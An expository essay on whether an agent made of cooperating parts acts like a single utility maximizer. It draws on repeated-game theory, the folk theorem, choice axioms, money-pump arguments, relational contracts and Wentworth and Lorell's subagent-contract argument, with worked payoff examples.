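# Whether an agent made of cooperating parts behaves like a single utility maximizer

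## Repeated games between the parts of one agent, and what a utility maximizer is

A composite agent is a system whose behavior results from the interaction of several parts, each with its own preferences. A committee is a clear example, since its members want different things but outsiders see only its decisions. A person over time is another, if we treat tonight's self, who wants a third drink, and tomorrow's self, who will have the headache, as separate decision-makers. An AI system can also be a composite agent, for example if one component proposes actions and another, trained on a different objective, can veto them.

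Economists and philosophers often model an agent as a utility maximizer, which roughly means that it ranks the possible outcomes and takes the highest-ranked one it can get. Some influential arguments about advanced AI start from the claim that any sufficiently capable agent will choose this way, because an agent that doesn't will accept avoidable losses. It is unclear whether the model fits an agent made of cooperating parts. Each part may have its own ranking but cooperate only because it expects the others to reward or punish it later. The theory of repeated games is the standard tool for studying such cooperation.

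### The prisoner's dilemma, played many times

In this example, a composite agent has two parts that simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect in each period. On a committee, cooperating could mean voting for the other member's project. The table gives the payoffs for one period, with part 1's payoff listed first.

| | Part 2 cooperates | Part 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Part 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
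| **Part 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the parts met only once, both would defect. A part gets 3 instead of 2 by defecting against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 by defecting against a defector, so defecting is better whatever the other part does. Each would then get 1, when both could have had 2 by cooperating.

Repetition can change this, because a part can make its conduct tomorrow depend on what the other does today. Whether it does depends largely on how the relationship ends. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, works through the case in which everyone knows the final period in advance. Both players defect in that period regardless of the past, because nothing comes after it. Since they know this in advance, they have no reason to cooperate in the period before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. A constant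 chance of ending does not cause this. If the relationship has a one in ten chance of stopping after each period, the expected future is as long after fifty periods as it was at the start, and Rasmusen treats such a game as an infinite one with discounting.

Discounting means a part cares less about later payoffs. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that the part gives to the next period relative to the present one, so a payoff t periods away has weight δᵗ. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, multiply the discounted sum by (1−δ) to turn it into an average. A part that gets 2 in every period then has an average payoff of 2.

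The simplest strategy that can keep cooperation going is grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. Suppose both parts follow it. A part that goes on cooperating averages 2. A part that defects gets 3 now and at most 1 in every later period, since the other part will never cooperate again, which gives an average of 3(1−δ) + δ. Cooperation therefore holds if

2 ≥ 3(1−δ) + δ

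The right-hand side is 3 − 2δ, so the condition is δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.9 a defector averages only 1.2. At δ = 0.3 it averages 2.4, and the threat doesn't deter it. Permanent defection is the harshest penalty available in this game, so no other strategy would keep less patient parts cooperating steadily. Fudenberg and Maskin describe the same jump in their own prisoner's dilemma, where defection in every period is the only equilibrium when δ is below 1/2, and many others appear at 1/2.

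A threat deters only if the part that makes it would have reason to carry it out. Game theorists formalize this as a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no part gains by deviating after any history, even one that never occurs. Grim trigger qualifies when δ is at least 1/2. Once either part has defected, each expects the other to defect forever, so its best reply is to defect too.

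Rasmusen points out that tit-for-tat, the more famous strategy of copying the other player's last move, mostly does not qualify. After a single defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other. With the payoffs above, the part that retaliates gets 3, then 0, then 3 again, for a discounted average of 3/(1+δ). Ignoring the defection would have given it an average of 2, so retaliating is at least as good only when δ is at most 1/2. By the same arithmetic, deterring the original defection requires a δ of at least 1/2, so both conditions hold only when δ is exactly 1/2.

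Punishment need not last forever. Both parts could defect for T periods after any defection and then go back to cooperating; a stretch of play like this, in which the defector does worse than under cooperation, is a punishment phase. Defecting gains a part 1 immediately (3 instead of 2) and costs it 1 in each of the T periods that follow, so cooperation survives if

δ + δ² + … + δ^T ≥ 1

A one-period punishment never suffices for a δ below 1. Two periods suffice once δ reaches about 0.62, and the threshold falls toward 1/2 as the number of punishment periods, T, grows. Both parts lose during the punishment, so they might agree to call it off.

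### The folk theorem

Patient parts can sustain other outcomes besides steady cooperation. The range of these outcomes depends on each part's minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the running example this is 1 for both parts, because a part can guarantee itself at least 1 by always defecting, and its opponent can hold it to at most 1 by doing the same.

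Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player version of the folk theorem applies to any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than its minimax payoff. For each such pair, there is a threshold below 1 such that, for every δ between the threshold and 1, a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists with exactly those averages. The pairs the game can produce include mixtures of the four outcomes, which the players arrange by making their actions depend on a random draw that both can see.

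Their proof gives the strategies explicitly. The players follow the agreed pattern until one of them deviates. Each then plays an action that holds the other to its minimax payoff for a fixed number of periods, after which they return to the pattern. Any deviation during the punishment restarts it. The punishment must be long enough to cancel the gain from deviating and short enough that completing it is still better than getting the minimax payoff forever. In the prisoner's dilemma, a part holds the other to its minimax payoff by defecting, so the T-period punishment above is an example of this strategy.

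On a graph with part 1's average on one axis and part 2's on the other, the payoffs in question fill a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5). Some of the arrangements inside it, or on its upper edge, are quite lopsided. Suppose that a public draw has both parts cooperate with probability 0.6, and with probability 0.4 lets part 1 defect while part 2 cooperates. The averages are 2.4 for part 1 and 1.2 for part 2. Part 2 is being used, in a sense, but if any departure leads to permanent defection it would get only 1, and it puts up with the arrangement as long as

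0.2δ ≥ 1 − δ

that is, as long as δ is at least 5/6. The left side is what it stands to lose later and the right side is the one unit that it can grab now. At δ = 0.9, then, equal cooperation is an equilibrium, and so is this arrangement, and so is its mirror image with part 2 on top. Permanent defection is an equilibrium too, as it is at any level of patience.

The result requires that the parts be patient and that they not know of a last period, though the second condition can be relaxed. Fudenberg and Maskin show that in a long but finite game, a small probability that a player is "crazy", meaning committed to some pattern of punishment whatever its own payoffs, is enough to restore roughly the whole set of outcomes. One can pick out any outcome in the set by choosing the kind of craziness.

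With three or more players, a further condition is that the set of payoffs must have as many dimensions as there are players, so that one player's payoff can vary separately from the others'. Otherwise players can't be rewarded for carrying out a punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin give a three-player game in which all three always receive the same payoff. The minimax payoff is 0, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4. Parts with identical interests can't hurt one part without hurting themselves equally.

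Finally, the parts must be able to see what the others did, or infer it well enough. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, prove a version of the theorem for players who observe only a noisy public result of their actions. Their main requirement is, in effect, that the players can tell who deviated. For any two players, there must be a way of playing in which a deviation by one never produces the same distribution of results as a deviation by the other. A committee that learns only the total of a secret ballot could have trouble meeting this requirement.

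Where the conditions hold, game theory predicts very little. Rasmusen concludes that it is meaningless to claim that some behavior in an infinitely repeated game arises in a perfect equilibrium, since practically any behavior does. Greater patience only adds to the behaviors that can. If one pair of parts settles into equal cooperation while another pair with the same payoffs settles into the 2.4 and 1.2 arrangement, something other than their preferences and patience must explain the difference.

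### One ranking behind every choice

The term "utility maximizer" has a precise meaning in the theory of choice. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) starts from behavior alone, recording which alternative an agent picks from every possible menu, where a menu is any nonempty subset of the alternatives. The agent's choices are rationalizable if there is a single ranking such that, on every menu, the agent picks the highest-ranked option. The agent need not have the ranking in mind, or have a mind at all, as long as it behaves as if it consulted one. A utility function expresses the ranking in numbers, with higher numbers for better options.

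This puts no limit on what the agent wants, and Osborne and Rubinstein note that someone who always picks the most painful option would pass. But it tightly limits which combinations of choices are allowed. With three alternatives, there are 24 ways to choose one option from each menu of two or three, and only six of them fit a ranking. The ranking must also place one option in each menu strictly above the others. If ties were allowed, any behavior would pass, because the agent could be ranking all the options as equal.

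Osborne and Rubinstein prove that, for a finite set of alternatives, some ranking explains an agent's choices exactly when those choices satisfy property α. This property requires that if the agent's pick from a large menu is also on a smaller menu drawn from it, the agent picks it there too. One of their examples that violates the property is an agent who prefers the middle candidate. From five political candidates ordered from left to right, the agent chooses the third. If the two on the left drop out, the agent chooses the fourth, which is now in the middle, although the third is still running. The first choice requires ranking the third candidate above the fourth, and the second requires the reverse, so no single ranking explains both.

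Most choices involve risk, and for these the standard account comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in 1944. They considered preferences over lotteries, which give each of several outcomes some probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out their conditions as four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent finds at least one of them at least as good as the other.
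- **Transitivity:** if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** if B is at least as good as A, this remains so when the agent faces each of them only with probability p, and the same third option otherwise.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if one can assign a number, called a utility, to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The agent's preferences between lotteries determine the relative spacing of the utilities. For example, if an agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam,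 and finds a trip to Bangkok as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

The zero point and unit of that scale are arbitrary, so the utilities of two agents cannot be compared without a further assumption. In the prisoner's dilemma, therefore, the 2 that each part gets from cooperation does not show whether they benefit equally. All the reasoning about δ compares each part's payoffs only with that part's other payoffs.

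Completeness is the most contested of the axioms here. It excludes unranked pairs, where an agent finds neither option at least as good as the other. This differs from indifference, where the agent finds each at least as good as the other. The agent might express no preference in either case, but a small improvement can distinguish the two. Adding a dollar to one option will make an indifferent agent prefer that option, but it may make no difference if the pair is unranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of making two more people literate versus having two more people live to sixty. A dollar is unlikely to settle the choice for someone who can't compare those.

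Whether an agent can have such gaps depends on what we mean by a preference. If preferences are just dispositions to choose, they are automatically complete, because the agent has to choose something. If they are judgments about which option is better, the agent may not have made one for every pair of options.

### The money pump

The usual argument that an agent's choices should fit a ranking is that an agent whose choices don't can be caught in a money pump. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences than if it had not traded. Philosophers and economists have used such arguments since at least the 1950s.

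In Osborne and Rubinstein's version, an agent chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, and will pay at least $1 to exchange any of the three goods for the one it prefers. The agent starts with a. A trader offers it c in exchange for a and $1, then b for c and another $1, and then a for b and a third $1. The agent accepts each offer and ends up with a again but $3 poorer, and the trader can then repeat the same trades.

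Cycles like this needn't come from stupidity. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a job candidate choosing between three posts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500, and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers the more prestigious of two neighboring ranks because the difference in pay is small, but prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because that difference is large enough to outweigh prestige. A dean who takes a $20 bribe for each change of contract can collect $60 after three changes and leave the candidate with the original offer.

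The agent that always picks the middle candidate has no obvious cycle of this kind, but Osborne and Rubinstein show that it can be exploited too, as can every agent that violates property α. Suppose the agent is choosing among signed portraits of five candidates and holds the third candidate's. A trader offers to swap it for the fourth's or the fifth's, for a fee. The agent picks the middle of those three, the fourth. The trader then offers to swap that for any of the other four, for another fee. With all five available, the agent picks the third again.

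How much the money pump proves is open to dispute. Osborne and Rubinstein remark that it works only on an agent that fails to notice the trick, and they leave readers to judge whether it justifies assuming that an agent has a ranking. Gustafsson requires a money pump to work even on an agent that knows the whole sequence of offers in advance. Such an agent can escape the simple three-trade cycle by looking ahead, so he constructs other sequences meant to catch it. He argues that there are compelling money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, and something slightly weaker for continuity. Whether these arguments succeed depends heavily on how an agent makes choices over time.

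A more basic difficulty for a composite agent is that its preferences can be inconsistent even when each part's preferences are consistent. Majority voting is the classic example. One committee member ranks three proposals a, b, c from best to worst, a second ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b. Each ranking is consistent, but two-to-one majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, which is the cycle that the trader exploited.

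Economists face a related problem when they treat all the consumers in an economy as one "representative" consumer who maximizes utility, as many macroeconomic models do. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argues that this has no plausible formal justification. He uses theorems by Hugo Sonnenschein and Gérard Debreu about market demand to show that a group of maximizers may choose x over y in one situation and y over x in another, which a single maximizer would never do. Even when a group does choose like a single maximizer, the representative consumer can prefer one situation to another while every actual consumer prefers the opposite, as in a numerical example by Michael Jerison that Kirman cites.

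Consumers in a market respond to prices, and the committee members above simply vote for what they like. The parts of a composite agent that plays a repeated game depend on each other much more closely. In equilibrium, each part's strategy is a best reply to what the others do and would do after every possible history. Each part is therefore a utility maximizer, but the whole agent may or may not be one.

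## How an internal equilibrium changes what the whole chooses

In each period of the prisoner's dilemma, the two parts together produce one of four joint actions: both cooperate, both defect, or either one defects alone. An outsider can treat this joint action as the whole's choice from a menu of four and ask whether one ranking accounts for its choices over time. Economists have studied groups this way. In 2000, Yves Sprumont asked which patterns of joint choice a group of self-interested individuals could produce, and *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium* (Crescenzi, 2025) extends his work.

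The options here are the joint actions of a single period. A utility function over whole histories could represent more patterns of choice, because it could rank the same joint action differently depending on what came before.

The obvious candidate for the whole's utility function is a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, with positive weights. With weights w₁ and w₂, mutual cooperation is worth 2w₁ + 2w₂, and mutual defection is worth w₁ + w₂. If only part 1 defects, the sum is 3w₁, and if only part 2 defects, it is 3w₂. Mutual cooperation has the highest sum as long as neither weight is more than twice the other. Two parts that always cooperate therefore choose as a single agent would if it cared about both of them without favoring either too heavily.

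### Weights that move after a defection

Suppose a part that defects must, as penance, cooperate for one period while the other defects, after which both go back to cooperating. If part 1 defected, it gets 0 in the penance period and part 2 gets 3.

Part 1 has reason to accept this penance if it is patient enough. If it refuses and defects again, it gets 1 instead of 0 now, but it must do the penance in the next period and get 0 instead of 2. Refusing therefore gains it 1 now and loses it 2 one period later, so it accepts if δ is at least 1/2. The original defection brings the same gain and loss, so the same δ deters it.

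The penance is efficient, since no available outcome would make part 1 better off without making part 2 worse off. A weighted sum can also explain it if part 2's weight is at least twice part 1's. With weights of 1 and 3, for example, the penance is worth 9 and mutual cooperation 8, but with equal weights of 1, the penance is worth 3 and mutual cooperation 4. So the whole chooses as if the parts counted about equally in ordinary periods, and as if part 2 counted at least twice as much after part 1 defects.

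One fixed pair of weights, exactly 1 and 2, fits both choices, but only because it makes mutual cooperation and part 1's penance worth 6 each, so the whole could pick either. These weights don't fit when part 2 is the offender, because the whole would choose part 2's penance even though it is worth only 3. So no fixed weights fit an arrangement that punishes whichever part defects.

### A choice that no weights explain

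After a defection under grim trigger, each part gets 1 per period forever, even though mutual cooperation is still available and would give each 2. For any positive weights on the parts' payoffs, the weighted sum is twice as large under mutual cooperation as under mutual defection.

The whole chose mutual cooperation before the defection and mutual defection afterward, from the same menu. Someone who saw only the later periods could conclude that the whole ranks mutual defection highest, because only the earlier choices rule that out.

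If the parts play the game only once, both defect, and if we restrict what one of them can do, the other still defects. A single ranking of the four joint actions accounts for these choices, with mutual defection at the top, the two lone defections in the middle and mutual cooperation at the bottom. The whole is then a utility maximizer in the strict sense, but neither part would endorse its utility function, since both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Parts that play repeatedly under grim trigger, by contrast, serve their common interest until the first defection and then stop, so no fixed ranking of the joint actions fits their choices both before and after it.

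Shorter punishments have the same effect while they last. Suppose both parts respond to any defection by defecting for two periods and then returning to cooperation. In each of those two periods, the whole makes a Pareto-dominated choice, meaning that another available option would be better for at least one part and worse for neither.

### An option that matters though nobody takes it

The whole's choices can also change when an option is added, even if no part ever uses it. For example, the prisoner's dilemma could include a third action, E, that yields a very high payoff against a trusting partner and a low one against a wary partner. On a committee, E might be a maneuver that takes a colleague's entire budget if the colleague isn't guarding it.

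| | Part 2 cooperates | Part 2 defects | Part 2 plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Part 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | −3, 5 |
| **Part 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| **Part 1 plays E** | 5, −3 | 0.5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Let δ be 0.6. If the parts can only cooperate or defect, grim trigger sustains cooperation, because a defector averages 1.8 instead of 2.

With E available, the most profitable way to cheat a cooperator is to play E and earn 5. The punishment gets no harsher, because a part that always defects gets at least 1 whatever the other does. Steady cooperation therefore requires

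2 ≥ 5(1−δ) + δ

The right-hand side is 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 3/4. At 0.6 the cheat averages 2.6, and cooperation collapses.

The parts can't settle on something less ambitious, such as taking turns exploiting each other. A part will pass up an immediate gain of g only if switching actions would lose it at least as much later. Its later average payoff can't fall below 1, so the later average it expects from complying must exceed 1 by at least g(1−δ)/δ, which is two thirds of g at δ = 0.6. The next table applies this condition to every joint action, leaving out mirror images.

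| Joint action | Gain each part could make by switching | Sum of later averages needed | Sum of payoffs it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 6 | 4 |
| E against a cooperator | 0 and 4 | 4.67 | 2 |
| Defection against a cooperator | 2 and 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Both play E | 1 and 1 | 3.33 | 0 |
| E against a defector | 0.5 and 0 | 2.33 | 1.5 |
| Both defect | 0 and 0 | 2 | 2 |

No joint action produces a sum above 4, so later play cannot provide the 6 required for mutual cooperation, or the 4.67 required for one part to play E against a cooperator. Without mutual cooperation, the highest sum left is 3, which rules out defection against a cooperator and both parts playing E. The highest sum is then 2, which rules out E against a defector and leaves only mutual defection. A public random draw would not help, since it can only average over the same joint actions. The argument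 applies only if neither part randomizes in private.

So the whole chooses mutual cooperation from the menu of four joint actions but mutual defection from the menu of nine, even though neither part ever plays E. Because mutual defection was also among the four, this violates property α, just as always picking the middle candidate does.

The reversal depends on the parts cooperating when they have the small menu. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium there, and two parts stuck in it would defect with or without E, so there would be no reversal.

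E matters only when the game is repeated. In a single round, both parts defect whether or not E is available. Defecting beats cooperating whatever the other part does, and once neither part expects cooperation, E does worse than defecting too. Crescenzi makes this point more generally for games played once. He adapts property α to games by requiring that a combination of strategies that is a solution remain one when the players lose some of their other strategies. He also requires merging consistency, which applies when menus grow and means that a combination that solves two games must also solve the merged game. Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, always satisfies both conditions. According to Crescenzi, Sprumont had shown that a group's joint choices can be explained as Nash equilibria of some fixed individual preferences if and only if they meet two conditions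 nearly the same as these.

The actions in a repeated game need not meet either condition, even though the parts' complete strategies are in equilibrium. Merging, for example, fails at δ = 0.6. Cooperation holds when the parts can only cooperate or defect. It also holds, just barely, when they can only cooperate or play E, because a part that cheats gets 5 once and then 0 while both play E, for an average of exactly 2, the same as cooperating. When all three actions are available, cooperation fails because a part can cheat by playing E and then defect to escape the punishment.

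An unused option can also make cooperation possible. At δ = 0.4, parts that can only cooperate or defect are too impatient to cooperate, since a defector averages 2.2. Now add an action P that always earns 0 for the part playing it and leaves the other part with −1 unless that part also plays P. If both respond to any defection by playing P forever, a defector averages 3(0.6) = 1.8, and cooperation holds. The threat is credible because a part that stopped playing P while the other continued would get −1. Neither part uses P while cooperation lasts, but both would start defecting if P were removed.

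### What an observer would see

If the parts see each other's actions and never make mistakes, they never have to punish anyone, so a thousand periods of grim trigger look like a thousand periods of cooperation. An observer who believed that the whole maximizes the sum of its parts' payoffs would have predicted every period correctly.

The same record is compatible with at least three agents, which differ only in what they would do after a defection. An agent that maximizes the sum would cooperate again immediately. One whose parts play grim trigger would never cooperate again, and one whose parts impose a one-period penance would favor the injured part for one period. The parts of the last two agents cooperate only because a defection would be punished, so their observed behavior depends on a response that the record does not show.

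Changes in the menu are easier to observe because no member has to defect. If a committee gives its members new powers and cooperation ends even though nobody uses them, an outsider can see that cooperation has ended. But the outsider has to observe the whole under two different menus, and many records cover only one.

An error-free record can also vary over time, since the parts may have agreed on a pattern that varies. In *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, Rasmusen (1992) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, sufficiently patient players can produce any sequence of actions over any finite number of periods in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In one of his examples, a prisoner's dilemma, both players defect in period 1, only player 2 defects in period 2, only player 1 defects in periods 3 and 4, and only player 2 defects in period 5. Both cooperate from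 period 6 on. Any departure from this sequence leads to permanent defection. With the payoffs of the running example, the parts would follow the sequence if δ were above about 0.65.

An observer of the first five periods would see three different joint actions chosen from the same menu, though no part had broken any agreement. Rasmusen points out that familiar results about average payoffs obscure this possibility, because five unusual periods hardly affect an average over an infinite future. Constant cooperation is therefore not the only error-free record that a composite agent can leave, though it is the simplest and probably the one that parts with symmetric interests would aim for.

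### When noise sets off punishments

In practice, parts often can't see exactly what the others did. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, study how this affects a cartel, whose member firms agree to restrict output to keep the price high. They object that in earlier cartel models the incentives worked so perfectly that "the deterrent mechanisms are never observed". In their model, each firm sees the market price but not the other firms' output or the fluctuations in demand. The firms agree on a trigger price. When the price falls below it, they all switch for a fixed time to the larger outputs they would choose without a cartel, then return to restricted output. Sometimes weak demand alone sets off such a price war. Every firm can work out that nobody cheated, since cheating wasn't profitable, but they still carry out the punishment because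 overproducing would be profitable if low prices had no consequences. Because demand in each period is independent of demand in the period before, the firms' market prospects are the same during a price war as outside it, yet they choose different outputs. In a numerical example that Green and Porter say roughly matches estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks.

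The two parts of the running example would behave similarly if, in each period, there were a 1% chance that one of them defected by accident. Under grim trigger, the whole would cooperate for about a hundred periods on average and then defect forever. With two-period punishments, it would spend about 2% of its time in mutual defection. An observer could predict these episodes by knowing what happened in the previous two periods, but not by recording only the menu and the choice.

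### Agreements that carry their past with them

The past matters for only a limited time in a price war, but some agreements depend on it permanently, and even the best agreement available to the parties can be one of these. Economists who study organizations use the term "relational contract" for an agreement that no court enforces and that holds only because each side values the continuing relationship.

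*Building Routines* (Chassang 2010) examines two players with conflicting interests who don't both know what cooperation would consist of. One example is a new plant manager and her maintenance team. In each period, she decides whether to work with the team, at some loss to herself. If she does, the team benefits and then picks a repair procedure from those feasible that day. Some procedures take effort and may get the machine running, while others take no effort and accomplish nothing. The team knows which are which, but the manager doesn't.

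When an unfamiliar procedure fails, the manager can't tell whether the team was unlucky or idle. If she always let it pass, the team would idle, so she has to withdraw some of the time, which hurts both. Once a procedure has worked, she knows it is genuine. She can then ask for it whenever it is feasible and check that the team uses it, so she need not punish anyone if it fails. Chassang finds that learning may stop early for this reason. Each procedure she learns about reduces what she could gain from learning another, while trying a new one still risks a punishment that hurts both. At some point it becomes best to stick with the known procedures as a routine.

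He works out the case of two genuine procedures, one better than the other. Under his assumptions about costs and patience, if the difference between them is small enough, the first to succeed becomes permanent in every efficient equilibrium, even though both players know that there is another and what it would yield. Which one succeeds first depends on chance, including which procedures are feasible in the early periods. Two plants with identical managers and teams can therefore end up with different routines, one less productive than the other.

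A single agent that learns by trial and error can also settle on the second-best option. In Chassang's model, however, the conflict between the parts matters, because the team knows from the start which procedure is better. If the manager knew too, every efficient equilibrium would use only the better one. The whole contains the information it needs, but its parts have no easy way to share it credibly. This assumes that the players can't usefully describe a procedure until the team has used it, which seems reasonable for tacit skills and less so for anything one could write in a manual.

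*Power dynamics in organizations* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2017) models a principal who has the authority to decide on projects and an agent who knows which projects are available. Suppose each has a favorite project that gives that party a payoff of 3 and the other a payoff of 2. The agent's favorite is always available. The principal's is available half the time, and only the agent can tell when. A default project gives both of them nothing.

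The principal would like the agent to propose her favorite project whenever it is available and his own otherwise, which gives each an average of 2.5. But the agent would be tempted to say that hers is never available, and in the model she can't pay him for honesty. She can only reward him with future power. Li and colleagues show that, under the best contract for the principal, the payoff promised to the agent rises whenever he chooses her favorite and falls whenever he chooses his own, even if his was the only good project available, because she can't verify this.

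These promises accumulate until, after a random but finite time, they stop changing and the relationship stays the same forever. In one possible ending, the agent gets his favorite in every period, which gives him 3 and the principal 2. In another, the principal accepts only her own favorite and falls back on the default when it is unavailable, so the agent averages 1 and she averages 1.5. Both endings occur with positive probability. For some other values of the payoffs and δ, there is a third ending, in which the parties choose the default every time.

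Even if neither party breaks the agreement, the organization's weights can shift and it can make dominated choices. In the early periods, it picks the principal's favorite over the agent's when both are available. Once the agent has earned full power, it picks his favorite over hers from the same menu, as if his interests had come to count for more. If he has lost power instead, in some periods it picks the default, which gives each of them 0, over his favorite, which gives him 3 and her 2, and no positive weights could explain that choice. Li and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why similar firms organize differently and continue to perform differently.

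Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power* (2017) applies the model to the Sears mail-order catalog. The catalog had once brought in a large share of the retailer's revenue, and its managers had gained more power each year until top executives could not overrule them. By the early 1990s the catalog was losing a lot of money, and analysts had been urging Sears for years to put the resources into its stores. Powell says even the company knew that continuing the catalog was bad for it overall. The example illustrates the model but doesn't test it, and inertia might explain the delay equally well. According to the model, Sears could have taken the power back only by breaking the kind of promise it relied on to motivate its other managers.

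## The view that bargaining turns the parts into one utility maximizer

An organization wastes a possible gain when it settles for a project worth nothing to either of its two parties, although another would benefit both. Some researchers think capable parts would not let such waste last, because they could all gain from a new agreement whenever they would all like to change the whole's choice. Once they have made every worthwhile agreement, the whole should choose as a single utility maximizer would.

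*Why Not Subagents?* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2023) gives the most explicit argument for this view. Wentworth had argued in a 2019 essay that a group could be impossible to exploit and still have no utility function. He and Lorell credit Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with the argument that changed Wentworth's mind. They present it as an intuitive sketch and hope someone else will make it rigorous.

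### The pizza contract

Their example has two parts, John and David, who must share a pizza. Each topping has a utility for each of them.

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheese** | 0 | 0 |
| **Mushroom** | 1 | 2 |
| **Pepperoni** | 2 | 3 |
| **Anchovy** | 3 | 1 |
| **Sausage** | 4 | 4 |

Several times in a row, someone offers to swap John and David's current pizza for one with a randomly chosen topping. Either can veto, so they swap only if both prefer the new topping. They would swap mushroom for pepperoni, for example, but John would veto swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David would veto swapping anchovy for pepperoni.

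The pair's choices therefore depend on what happened earlier. If they already have anchovy or mushroom, they keep it when offered the other. No trader can lead them back to a topping they have traded away, because every swap they accept makes both of them better off. But no utility function fits their choices. If we treat unranked toppings as equally good, mushroom must equal anchovy and anchovy must equal pepperoni. Mushroom must then equal pepperoni, but both of them prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

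Wentworth and Lorell propose that John and David sign a contract before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto over swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his over swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now has a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Each will sometimes accept a swap he dislikes, but together the two concessions can let the pair trade mushroom for pepperoni, which both prefer.

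Whether John and David both gain from the contract depends on the offers they receive. Suppose they start with cheese, and each offer is equally likely to be any of the other four toppings. With three offers, both do better under the contract, though John gets most of the benefit. With four offers, David does worse than he would without it, because he gives up anchovy too often.

To fix this, Wentworth and Lorell let chance decide whether each concession applies. They choose the probabilities so that the pair ends up with anchovy exactly as often as before. With three offers, John should always give up his veto and David should give up his with probability 2/3. The next table shows on how many evenings out of 64, on average, the pair would end up with each topping.

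| | No contract | Only John gives up his veto | Both give up their vetoes | Random contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mushroom** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Pepperoni** | 14 | 13 | 19 | 17 |
| **Anchovy** | 9 | 13 | 7 | 9 |
| **Sausage** | 37 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| **David's average utility** | 3.23 | 3.34 | 3.25 | 3.28 |
| **John's average utility** | 3.23 | 3.16 | 3.34 | 3.28 |

The last column differs from the first only in having three pepperoni pizzas in place of three mushroom ones. The two of them each gain only about 0.05 per evening, but neither gives up anything for it.

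### From one contract to a complete ranking

The general argument concerns what Wentworth and Lorell call strongly incomplete preferences. The whole agent prefers B to A but doesn't rank a third option, C, against either. In the pizza example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy.

The parts can then agree to prefer C to A with some probability, which makes C more frequent, and B to C with some other probability, which makes C less frequent. Because the frequency of C changes smoothly with both probabilities, some combination leaves it unchanged. The whole then gets B on some occasions when it would have had A, which every part prefers. So strongly incomplete preferences always give the parts a reason to sign a contract, at least if the relevant trades can occur.

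If the whole's preferences are not strongly incomplete, it already has a utility function, because unranked options can be treated as equally good. One can sort the options into groups whose members are unranked against each other. If the whole prefers one member of a first group to one member of a second, it prefers every member of the first to every member of the second. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives the utility function.

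Both possible outcomes of the random pizza contract lead to preferences like this. If David gives up his veto, the ranking is complete. If he keeps it, anchovy and pepperoni remain unranked against each other, but both now rank above mushroom, so they can have the same utility.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only preferences with a utility function are stable, because with any others, the parts could still gain by signing a contract. Most economists deny, as Kirman did, that real markets behave like one representative agent. Wentworth and Lorell reply that if this is true, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts and taking a share of the gains.

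### Soares on markets

Wentworth's earlier position was based partly on how markets behave. Suppose Alice cares more about peppers and Bob cares more about mushrooms, and an outsider offers their market 25,000 peppers in exchange for 10,000 mushrooms. The market's response depends on who owns what. It accepts if Alice owns nearly everything and refuses if Bob does.

Soares replied that this shows only that the market doesn't rank total quantities of peppers and mushrooms. The market could still rank assignments of goods to people, so that 25,000 peppers for Alice would be a different outcome from 25,000 peppers for Bob.

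Wentworth answered with two offers that the market would turn down even on that description. In the first, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms, so Alice refuses. In the second, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms, so Bob refuses. Accepting both offers would leave Alice with 2 extra peppers and Bob with what he had before.

Soares thought that intelligent traders would accept both offers and have Alice give Bob a pepper, which leaves each of them one pepper richer. He also thought they would not always need a side payment. Suppose they know that the market will be offered either a million dollars for Alice at a cost of one dollar to Bob, or the reverse, with equal probability. They can agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, which makes both of them much richer on average.

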